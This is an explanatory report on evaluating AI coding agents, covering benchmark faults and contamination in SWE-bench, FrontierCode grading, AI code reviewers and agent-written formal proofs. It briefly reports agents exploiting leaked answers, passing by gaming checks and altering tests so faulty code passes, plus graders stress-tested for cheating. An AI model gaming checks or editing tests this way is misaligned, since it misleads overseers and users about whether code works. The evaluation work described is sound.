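Before any agent tries the task, the team should run the grader on solutions it already knows are right or wrong. The engineer's original fix should pass and the untouched code should fail. The team should also write a plausible but wrong fix, perhaps one that exports small tables correctly but cuts off large ones, and a correct fix that works differently from the original. The grader is too weak if it passes the wrong fix and too strict if it fails the unusual correct one.

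The team also has to hide the answers. A copy of a code base often includes its full history, which can contain the change that fixed the bug. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) collected records of agents exploiting leaks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes closing these leaks by isolating the history and blocking network access.

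Finally, the team runs the agent several times on each task and reads the transcripts of what it did. An attempt may fail because of the agent, the task or the machine. In version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, for example, most of the remaining errors came from models refusing a task or exceeding the reply length limit, neither of which shows that the model can't program. The team also reads the successful attempts, since some agents pass by gaming the check.

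Benchmarks often contain faults even after all this. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed their ranking. A faulty suite may therefore be good enough for choosing between two agents but a poor guide to how much work either can do.

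### How much of a difference is luck?

If an agent passes a share p of n tasks, the standard 95% interval around its score is

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 500 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.5 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%, so a model that scores 82% on the same benchmark isn't clearly better. With a private suite of 50 broken-button tasks and the same pass rate, the interval is ±11 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 6,100 tasks.

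Comparing two models on the same tasks can give a more precise answer, because the uncertainty in the lead depends on how often the models disagree. Suppose model A solves 10 more of the 500 tasks than model B, a lead of 2 points. If A solved 40 tasks that B missed and B solved 30 that A missed, the interval around the lead is ±3.3 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. If A solved 12 that B missed and B solved only 2 that A missed, the interval is ±1.5 points, and the lead is probably real. A leaderboard that shows only the totals doesn't let readers tell these cases apart.

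The same agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by three models at SWE-bench Verified problems. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at the setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely words. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

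Averaging repeated runs makes a benchmark score more precise, but only up to a point. If an agent scores 80% on 500 tasks and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, averaging five runs narrows the 95% confidence interval from ±3.5 points to about ±2.3. Even unlimited reruns would leave it at ±1.9, because the 500 tasks are only a sample of the bugs an agent might face.

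Running each task several times also shows how consistent an agent is. Two agents might both score 80% on a suite of 500 tasks, one by solving the same 400 on every run and the other by solving every task four times out of five. A team can rely on the first agent once it knows which jobs to give that agent, but it has to check everything the second one does.

### The computer matters too

Agents install software, run tests and start other programs during an evaluation, so their scores depend on the machine. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, a post by Anthropic's engineers, reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous set-ups. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The scores of the top models on a leaderboard often differ by less than 6 points.

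ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of experiments with six set-ups, reports that allowing up to three times the specified resources mostly prevented spurious failures. If a container has no memory to spare, a brief spike can kill it even when the agent has done nothing wrong. Beyond three times, the extra resources helped agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before, perhaps because they could run heavier tools.

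No memory limit is neutral. A tight limit causes crashes that lower the score, and a very generous one lets agents pass with approaches that might not work on an ordinary machine. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to choose its limits. Its maintainers ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than needed, then looked for a reasonable setting that left the scores unchanged.

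The harness has a similar effect. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and length limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher. A score therefore describes a model with a particular harness on a particular machine. *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, another summary of Anthropic's post, recommends doubting any gap between scores of under 3 points unless the set-ups behind both are documented.

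### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench came out in 2023. Each problem pairs a real bug report or request with the change that resolved it. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and passes if its change satisfies the hidden tests. Many of the problems were vague or had unfair tests, so OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each one. The 500 best became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI companies soon quoted scores on it in most major model releases.

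By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the problems. As it reports in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

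Some tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", a name the original programmer chose but the problem description never mentions. A model that fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails. Other tests were too broad. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults, so a model that fixes only the described fault fails the tests for the other two.

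The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, so it overstates the benchmark's overall error rate. It still amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% had errors. If no model could honestly pass those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning a model was trained on the benchmark's problems or answers. It used GPT-5 to probe three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for what they had memorized. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word from code it hadn't been shown. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its fix, including line numbers, when given only the problem's identifier. Contamination was hard to avoid because the problems came from popular public projects.

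Unfair tests made the effect of contamination on scores worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named "edit_only" that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. A model that had never seen the answer could write better code and still score lower. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that others do the same. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

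SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, didn't last either. Its tasks are longer and more realistic, and contamination seemed much milder, but the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

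Many of the faults were familiar, such as overly strict tests and missing requirements, but some tests were so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. Models scored higher than the roughly 70% they could have reached if every broken task had been impossible, so they must have passed some of those tasks through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. OpenAI attributes the strict tests partly to the fact that programmers write tests to check the particular change they have just made, and have no reason to allow for every other way of making it.

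In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard be published with an audit trail. This would include the results of any audits, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially useful because a lead that disappears once the faulty tasks are removed probably had little to do with programming ability.

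### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even a fair set of tests covers only part of what a reviewer looks for. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes that AI had written to solve problems from the benchmark. Maintainers decide which changes go into an open-source project. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

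The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, a sign of how much reviewers differ. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. On that scale, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 points below the automatic grader's. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

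Some rejected changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug, despite passing every test. Anthropic's models improved over time, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

The agents had one attempt each and, unlike most human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. A single round of feedback might have made many of their changes acceptable. METR did make the comparison easier for them in one respect, by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the "half" shouldn't be applied to current agents. METR also found that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was growing, but this result disappeared when it looked only at the leading model of each period.

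### How FrontierCode grades a change

Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June 2026 with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and decided what an acceptable solution had to do. Version 2.0 keeps this method and combines six kinds of check.

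| What the grader looks for | How it checks |
|---|---|
| The change does what the task asked | It runs hidden tests |
| The same, where many designs would be acceptable | An AI model adapts the tests to the names and wording in the agent's solution, then the grader runs them |
| The project still builds and meets its style rules | It runs the project's own tools |
| The agent's new tests are meaningful | It runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
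| The change touches only what it needs to | It limits which files and how many lines may change |
| The code is readable and fits the project | An AI model scores it against written criteria |

Some of these criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse a change that fails one. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

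One task asks for a new function that handles every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the screen. The output is the same either way, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. This counted as a blocker, so the solution scored zero. Many reviewers would have asked only for a small correction. METR's maintainers disagreed with a third of their projects' past decisions, so one maintainer's list of blockers partly reflects personal taste.

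Before a grader is used, the maintainer plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a bad solution accepted, and then Devin looks for further ways to cheat. The maintainer also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check whether the grader wrongly rejects it. Four more solutions of different quality test whether the scores spread out as they should. Other reviewers then go over the task, and Cognition's researchers solve a random sample of the tasks themselves.

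Cognition says this process cut errors by 81%. In one place it describes the figure as fewer bad solutions accepted than on SWE-bench Pro, and in another as fewer grading errors of both kinds than on other leading benchmarks. Either would be a big improvement, but the measurement is Cognition's own. Cognition also keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't repeat the kind of audit that exposed problems in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info". An audit trail like Ganhotra's would help, and Cognition could publish one without releasing the tasks.

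Version 2.0, from October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning what a good engineer would do without being explicitly asked. For example, if a bug report describes a fault in one place and nearby code has the same fault, the agent should fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
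| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The share of its changes that cleared every blocker, and so were fit to merge, was probably higher, because acceptable solutions can lose marks for style.

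Cognition ranks its own model, SWE-2, on its own benchmark, which is a conflict of interest. But it published the new version's results even though SWE-2 fell from third place among these models to fifth. The 1.1 scores cover only 100 tasks, so the small gaps in that column mean little. The gaps on version 2.0 are much larger, and they clearly separate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra from the rest.

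### What suites cost and how long they last

FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. For 150 tasks, that is at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work by one expert. SWE-bench's creators collected their tasks automatically, which took far less work at first. But OpenAI's engineers then made about 5,100 reviews to produce SWE-bench Verified, and the later audit of 138 problems took at least 800 more. The benchmark still failed, even though much of the work saved on writing the tasks went into checking them.

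Careful benchmark authors also have to correct the solutions they take from real projects. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the real project merged. In one case, an automated audit found a security hole in the project's code, and Cognition reported it to the project's maintainers.

Running a suite can also take a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark with 34 very large tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language. Each attempt may last 20 hours and each model gets five attempts per task, so testing one model can take up to 3,400 hours of computer time, and 34 tasks are still a small sample.

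Evaluation suites become less useful as models improve. SWE-bench Verified was useful for about 18 months, and SWE-bench Pro for less. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 scored 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 89.9%, but only 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, where GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%. Nearly all the tasks in the older version had become easy for both models, so it could no longer show that GPT-6 Astra was far better at hard tasks. Terminal-Bench's maintainers now remove tasks that have become too easy, which keeps the benchmark useful but means that scores from different versions can't be compared directly.

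A private suite goes stale more slowly than a public one because its tasks are less likely to end up in training data, but it can still become too easy. A team can also tune its agent to the same 50 tasks for so long that the score rises while the agent gets no better at other work. The suite therefore needs a steady supply of new bugs for the agent to fix.

AI models can already do much of the maintenance. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI had Codex agents investigate them by running tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also independently reviewed each task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 to be broken. In the categories of fault that the agents flagged, the engineers agreed with them 74% of the time.

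The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that were too weak. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Missing this fault is worrying because a weak test lets bad code pass, while an overly strict test at least produces a failure that somebody may investigate.

Models can also write tests, propose alternative solutions and attack a grader, as Devin does for FrontierCode. Deciding what to accept is harder to delegate. When an AI model adapts FrontierCode's tests to an agent's solution, it has to distinguish superficial differences from real mistakes, and if it gets this wrong, it may adapt the test until faulty code passes. Cognition still pays maintainers for a week of their time per task to decide which faults should block a merge.

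## Can AI reviewers take over from human ones?

Cognition spends a week of an expert's time on each FrontierCode task. A company can't do that for every pull request, so AI reviewers now help with many of them. A study by He and colleagues found that automated reviews overtook human ones at the company that was trying to double its output.

### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer gets the changed lines in a single prompt and comments on them. It can't detect that a change breaks a file it hasn't seen. A review agent starts with the same lines and the author's description of the change, but it can also open other files, search the code base and its history, and run the program.

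*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports what ten models did while reviewing code. The models spent 75% of their steps reading and searching and only 8% running code, although running code can expose faults that are hard to find by reading. For example, when Claude Opus 5 reviewed a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, it fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code. The code found a video ID on only two of the nine livestream pages the model tested.

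Developers soon ignore a reviewer that posts every suspicion, so most systems filter their comments. One method is to have the model criticise and revise its own review before posting it. For all four models tested in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), this raised both the share of known bugs caught and the share of comments that were useful.

Anthropic sells a more elaborate system, modelled on the one it uses itself. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, several agents read each change in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. A verification step then checks suspected problems against how the code behaves and discards false alarms. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining problems by severity and posts comments on the relevant lines, but a person still has to approve the change.

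Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, but busy engineers may ignore bad comments without marking them, so the true error rate could be higher. The figure also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

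A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. The average developer at the company with the doubling target opened 44 pull requests in April 2026. Reviewing them all at $20 each would cost about $880 per developer, slightly more than the company was spending on Claude Code.

### How many bugs do AI reviewers find?

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,000 pull requests, each with a known bug, in 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the changes were merged. The AI agents reviewing the pull requests didn't know that the changes contained bugs. An agent succeeded if one of its five top-ranked comments described the known bug.

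| Model | Found, of bugs that people caught | Found, of bugs that people missed | Approximate cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $3.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.20 |

Overall, Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score today is probably higher. Opus 5 found almost two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, for about $3 a change, which is a very good reason to use an AI reviewer. But it still missed more than a quarter of all the bugs, so the case for relying on AI review alone is weaker.

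The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two large private code bases. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. That difference explains about a fifth of the drop in performance. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code in training.

Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Sometimes they believed the author's description of the code. Every model accepted a change to Selenium, a browser automation tool, even though the code didn't do what a comment and the pull request's description said it was supposed to do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites a study in which removing misleading descriptions restored AI reviewers' ability to find bugs, but warning the reviewers about the descriptions didn't.

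Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, so although Opus 5 made about six comments per change, it's unclear how many of the others were worth reading. Pereira and colleagues measured both how many known bugs AI reviewers found and how many of their comments were useful, though with older models such as GPT-5.2. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, yet AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that judged this reviewer by whether its comments made sense could easily overlook how many bugs it missed.

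Another benchmark, which Osmani cites, put the precision of the widely used reviewer CodeRabbit at around 49% in early 2026, so about half of its comments pointed to real problems. Stricter instructions don't reliably fix this. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more often.

### When two reviewers miss the same bugs

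Suppose a set of code changes contains 100 bugs, and reviewers A and B each miss 20 of them. If their misses are independent, B misses 20% of the 20 bugs that A missed, so 4 get past both. But if B misses half of the bugs that A missed, 10 get past both. B still misses 20 bugs in total, 10 that A missed and 10 that A caught, so testing A and B separately would not reveal the difference.

AI reviewers are likely to share blind spots because developers train them on similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Most of its evidence came from multiple-choice questions, so the finding may not apply to finding bugs.

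The evidence from code review is mixed. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. Osmani takes this as a strong argument for using several different reviewers. It may be, but false alarms and matters of taste would also produce little overlap. If all the comments were correct, each tool must have missed most of the problems.

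Yang and colleagues tested combinations of AI reviews on bugs that people had missed. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 49.0% of them, and an agent that pooled three reviews by the same model found 53.6%. Pooling reviews from three different models found 52.8%, so using different models didn't help. Both combinations cost more than three times as much as one review. A single reviewer asked for a more comprehensive list found 54.0%, at slightly lower cost than the standard review.

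Even repeated reviews by one model differ. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model had 52.2% of their combined findings in common. This helps explain why a second run can be useful, though it won't catch problems the model misses every time.

People and AI also tend to miss the same bugs, probably because some bugs are hard for any reviewer to find. Human reviewers had missed half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Opus 5 missed 28.1% of all the bugs but 35.8% of those that people had missed, so about 18% got past both. If the misses were independent, that figure would be about 14%.

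A person and an AI reviewing together would do that well only if the person read as carefully as before. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and didn't save any time.

Shared blind spots are most likely where agents review their own code. In the LeadDev survey, which CodeRabbit sponsored, 47% of respondents said this happens at their organisation. However, Kerner reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Verifying these flags removes false alarms but doesn't find the bugs the AI missed.

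Manual review may not be very thorough either. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated code as well as human-written code. Another 58% said they understood its intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

### Faster decisions, but not better reviews

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, used 1.02 million pull requests to compare reviews before and after 207 open-source projects brought in AI reviewers. In projects that adopted AI gradually, decision times fell by 2.5 days per thousand changed lines, from 8.5. In projects that moved quickly to agents after making little use of earlier AI reviewers, they fell by 4.5 days, from 10.4. Projects that had relied heavily on the earlier AI reviewers saw no significant change.

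Dividing review time by the number of lines makes reviews of large changes look faster, and agents in the two faster groups tended to review larger changes. But reviews that an agent started were also less likely to take more than two days, so at least part of the speedup is probably real.

People may also be doing less of the reviewing. In most reviews that agents started, the agent summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged it.

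The researchers judged quality by "review smells", signs of a poor process such as a missing description or a very large change. Between 69% and 76% of human-only reviews had at least one, compared with 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI. Most of the difference came from a smell called "review buddies", where one reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. A project where the same AI reviews every change has this smell automatically. The study gives no sign that AI improved reviews, but it didn't count bugs, so it doesn't show that more got through.

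Developers are more positive. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Of the respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made them worse. Yet developers who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume than those who didn't. The most likely explanation is that overloaded developers are more inclined to turn to AI, but using it hadn't solved their workload problem.

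### Which changes still need a person?

Newman and colleagues describe two opposite policies. Guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating system require a person to review every change. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

People who would let agents review everything point out that human reviewers are already unreliable. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to. AI reviewers don't get tired, and Yang and colleagues found that they were better than people at catching severe bugs, though worse at catching code that would be hard to maintain. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) describes this "software factory" model, in which nobody writes or reviews code and companies rely on guardrails and automation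 instead. They can release a change to a few users, watch for errors and undo it if something goes wrong. The OpenAI team that mostly stopped reviewing its agents' code similarly bet that mistakes would be easy to fix.

Watching production works only if a company can see the failures. In the LeadDev survey, just 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs track no review metrics. Undoing a change also can't repair some kinds of harm, such as data theft.

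Cate notes that most teams aren't building from scratch, so people and agents have to work on the same code. Many could use risk-based review, which gives the most attention to changes that could do the most damage. Osmani suggests a quick look and an automatic check for a change to a settings file. A change to payments would need tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a review by the person who owns that part of the system. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, would also send changes to access rules and database structure to an engineer who owns the area. He says most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for human review, people review that engineer's work until their record improves.

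Osmani has two other reasons for keeping people involved. An AI reviewer rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down, and a company can't hold a model accountable. LeadDev asked who would be responsible if one agent wrote the code, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it. The most common answer, at 48%, was the person who requested the change, who may never have read the code.

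Risk-based review fails when nobody recognises the risk. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The AI reviewer caught it. Sorting changes by the part of the system they touch would handle this case better than sorting by size. At Google, Boonstra's team attaches an AI-written guide to every pull request, with a risk assessment and a list of what might break. The guide directs reviewers' attention, but it may also lead them to overlook risks the AI missed.

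Some projects seem to leave the wrong changes unreviewed. Among projects that merge some code without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. It attributes the gap to projects skipping review of changes they consider less risky. But agents sometimes alter a test to make faulty code pass, so changes to tests deserve close attention.

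Yang and colleagues conclude that agents should work without human review only on narrow changes with minor consequences. That seems right for now, especially in private code bases, where the agents did worst. The limit could change quickly if AI reviewers keep improving as fast as they did in 2026.

### What a stable revert rate can show

The best real-world evidence for relying on AI reviewers comes from the company with the doubling target, where reverts stayed stable while human review declined. A large increase in obvious failures is unlikely, because engineers would have had to revert many more changes.

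The revert rate is a much weaker measure of rare, serious faults. Suppose a company reverts 200 of every 10,000 changes, and less human review raises the number of serious security holes from one to two. Even if engineers find the extra hole and revert the change, the total rises only from 200 to 201. Merge rates are even weaker evidence. At the company He et al. studied, AI-written changes were merged as often as others, but He et al. point out that more lenient or automated review makes any change easier to merge.

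A better test is for experts to audit a random sample of changes that only AI has reviewed. If a share q of changes has a serious fault, the chance of finding none in n audits is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n is 3/q. *Counting the Bandages* recommends that many clean audits, meaning audits that find no serious fault, before anyone claims that a kind of task needs no review. A company that can accept a serious fault in one change out of 1,000 would need about 3,000 of them. The auditors would have to be able to recognise such a fault, and the company would have to restart the count whenever it switched to a new model.

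## Can machine-checked proofs replace tests and review?

Even 3,000 clean audits would show only that serious faults are rare. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including inputs no tester or reviewer has thought of. Specialists have done this for decades, but mostly for small, critical programs because the proofs took so much expert work. Agents can now write many of these proofs.

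### How a proof covers every input

Formal verification needs a specification written in logic, a program, a proof that the program meets the specification, and a checker that confirms the proof. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lets programmers put the specification, program and proof in one file. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that adds the whole numbers from 0 to n. A precondition requires n to be at least 0, and a postcondition requires the result to equal n(n + 1)/2.

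The program starts with a total s and a counter i, both 0. On each pass through a loop it adds 1 to i and then adds i to s, and it stops when i reaches n. A test could check that n = 4 gives 10. To prove the result for every n, the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass. Here it is s = i(i + 1)/2. The invariant holds at the start, because both sides are 0. If it holds before a pass, the new total afterwards is

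i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2

which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i, so it still holds. The loop ends when i equals n, and the total is then n(n + 1)/2, as the postcondition requires.

Dafny does this algebra automatically, but a person or an agent usually has to find the invariant. Harder programs also need lemmas, which are smaller results that support the main proof. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple function that checks whether a list is in order and contains no value more than twice. The function's proof relies on 17 lemmas.

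Nobody has to trust the author of a proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. In Lean, a language for both mathematics and programming, a small program called the kernel does the final check. Dafny and Verus, which verifies Rust programs, require users to trust more software, including the part that translates the program into logic. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents building verified checkers for the solvers that Verus relies on, but users still have to trust Verus's translation of Rust.

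### Specifying a sorting program

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and so does one that always returns [1, 2, 3]. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof that either program meets it.

The specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with each value appearing the same number of times in both lists. If it required only that the same values appear in both, a program could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. Any program that meets the full specification sorts correctly.

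A machine-checked proof doesn't remove the oracle problem, because somebody still has to think of each clause the specification needs. An agent could prove that a leap-year function follows the "every four years" rule, and the function would still wrongly count 1900 as a leap year.

### Reading 25 lines instead of 5,000

Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, argues that AI reduces the human work verification requires. When agents write the proofs, a reviewer can read a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of generated code. Like compiler output, the code and proofs normally go unread, and an agent can regenerate them whenever the specification changes. In the layered model described earlier, this would raise φ, the amount of output a reviewer can handle per hour.

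It's unclear how much attention a formal specification would save reviewers. The specification has 200 times fewer lines, but a line of logic can take much longer to understand than a line of code. Hickey estimates that review would take over 90% less attention, but he hasn't measured this, and he has yet to run his planned experiment on how well engineers understand formal specifications.

In one small test on five Rust components, with one model and three runs per condition, asking an agent to specify and verify its own code cost at most 2.89 times as much as leaving the proofs out. For three of the components, it cost less than 1.4 times as much. If an agent can write a component for a few dollars, even triple that price is far less than the cost of a senior engineer's afternoon.

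### How often do agents succeed?

The results depend heavily on how much of the work is done before the agent starts. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the specifications for 43 code bases in Lean and asked them to write the code and proofs. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) started from descriptions in ordinary language, so its system had to write the specification too.

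| The agent starts with | It has to write | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Rust program, its specification and the necessary lemmas | The proof | 93.9% | Silva and colleagues |
| A Dafny program and its specification | Missing invariants and other hints | 92.7% | Breen and colleagues |
| Specifications for a whole Lean code base | All the code and proofs | 63% (27 of 43) | Ye and colleagues |
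| A Dafny specification for a competition problem | The program and proof | 56.4% | Breen and colleagues |
| A description in ordinary language | The specification, program and proof | 7.8% | Vempaty and colleagues |

The drop from over 90% to under 10% is too large to dismiss, but small differences between these figures aren't meaningful because they come from different models, budgets and problems. The 7.8% comes from a system built on Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models would probably do better.

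The high scores also leave out some of the difficulty. The 93.9% is Claude Opus 4.5's score on a benchmark that supplies the lemmas, at an average cost of $13.65 per proof. Silva and colleagues took six verified projects and removed the lemmas in stages, so that agents had to find their own. The strongest agent, which used a GPT-6 model, proved 52 of 60 sampled targets with all the lemmas removed. But it struggled with the longest proofs, which account for most of the tasks, so the researchers estimate it could reliably solve only 35% of all the tasks.

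Success rates also fall with difficulty in the other benchmarks. Breen and colleagues' system solved 75% of the easy competition problems and 28% of the hard ones. In Vero, the best agent proved none of the specifications in the hardest code bases. Agents tended to try to prove each specification separately, although they needed a shared library of lemmas about how the parts fit together.

### A loop that drafts and proves

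Agents rarely get a proof right on the first attempt, so most systems send the verifier's error messages back to the agent and let it try again. Forge, a system by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), does this for Java programs that control robots.

Claude Opus 4.8 writes the Java code from a list of requirements. Forge then extracts a model of the robot's modes and the transitions between them, such as a switch from moving to turning when an obstacle is near. It translates the model for three verifiers. Dafny checks each transition against its preconditions and postconditions. FDR4 looks for states where the program gets stuck or loops internally forever. Isabelle, a proof assistant, checks that every mode has a possible next step and that certain facts always hold. Forge traces each failure back to the Java code and turns it into an instruction for Claude's next draft.

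The researchers tried this on a ground robot, the safety controller of an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks. All 15 runs passed every check within two or three rounds. None of 30 single attempts did, though 11 of those didn't compile. In 15 more runs, Claude received errors from the compiler and the translation steps but nothing from the verifiers, and every run ended with code that failed at least one verifier.

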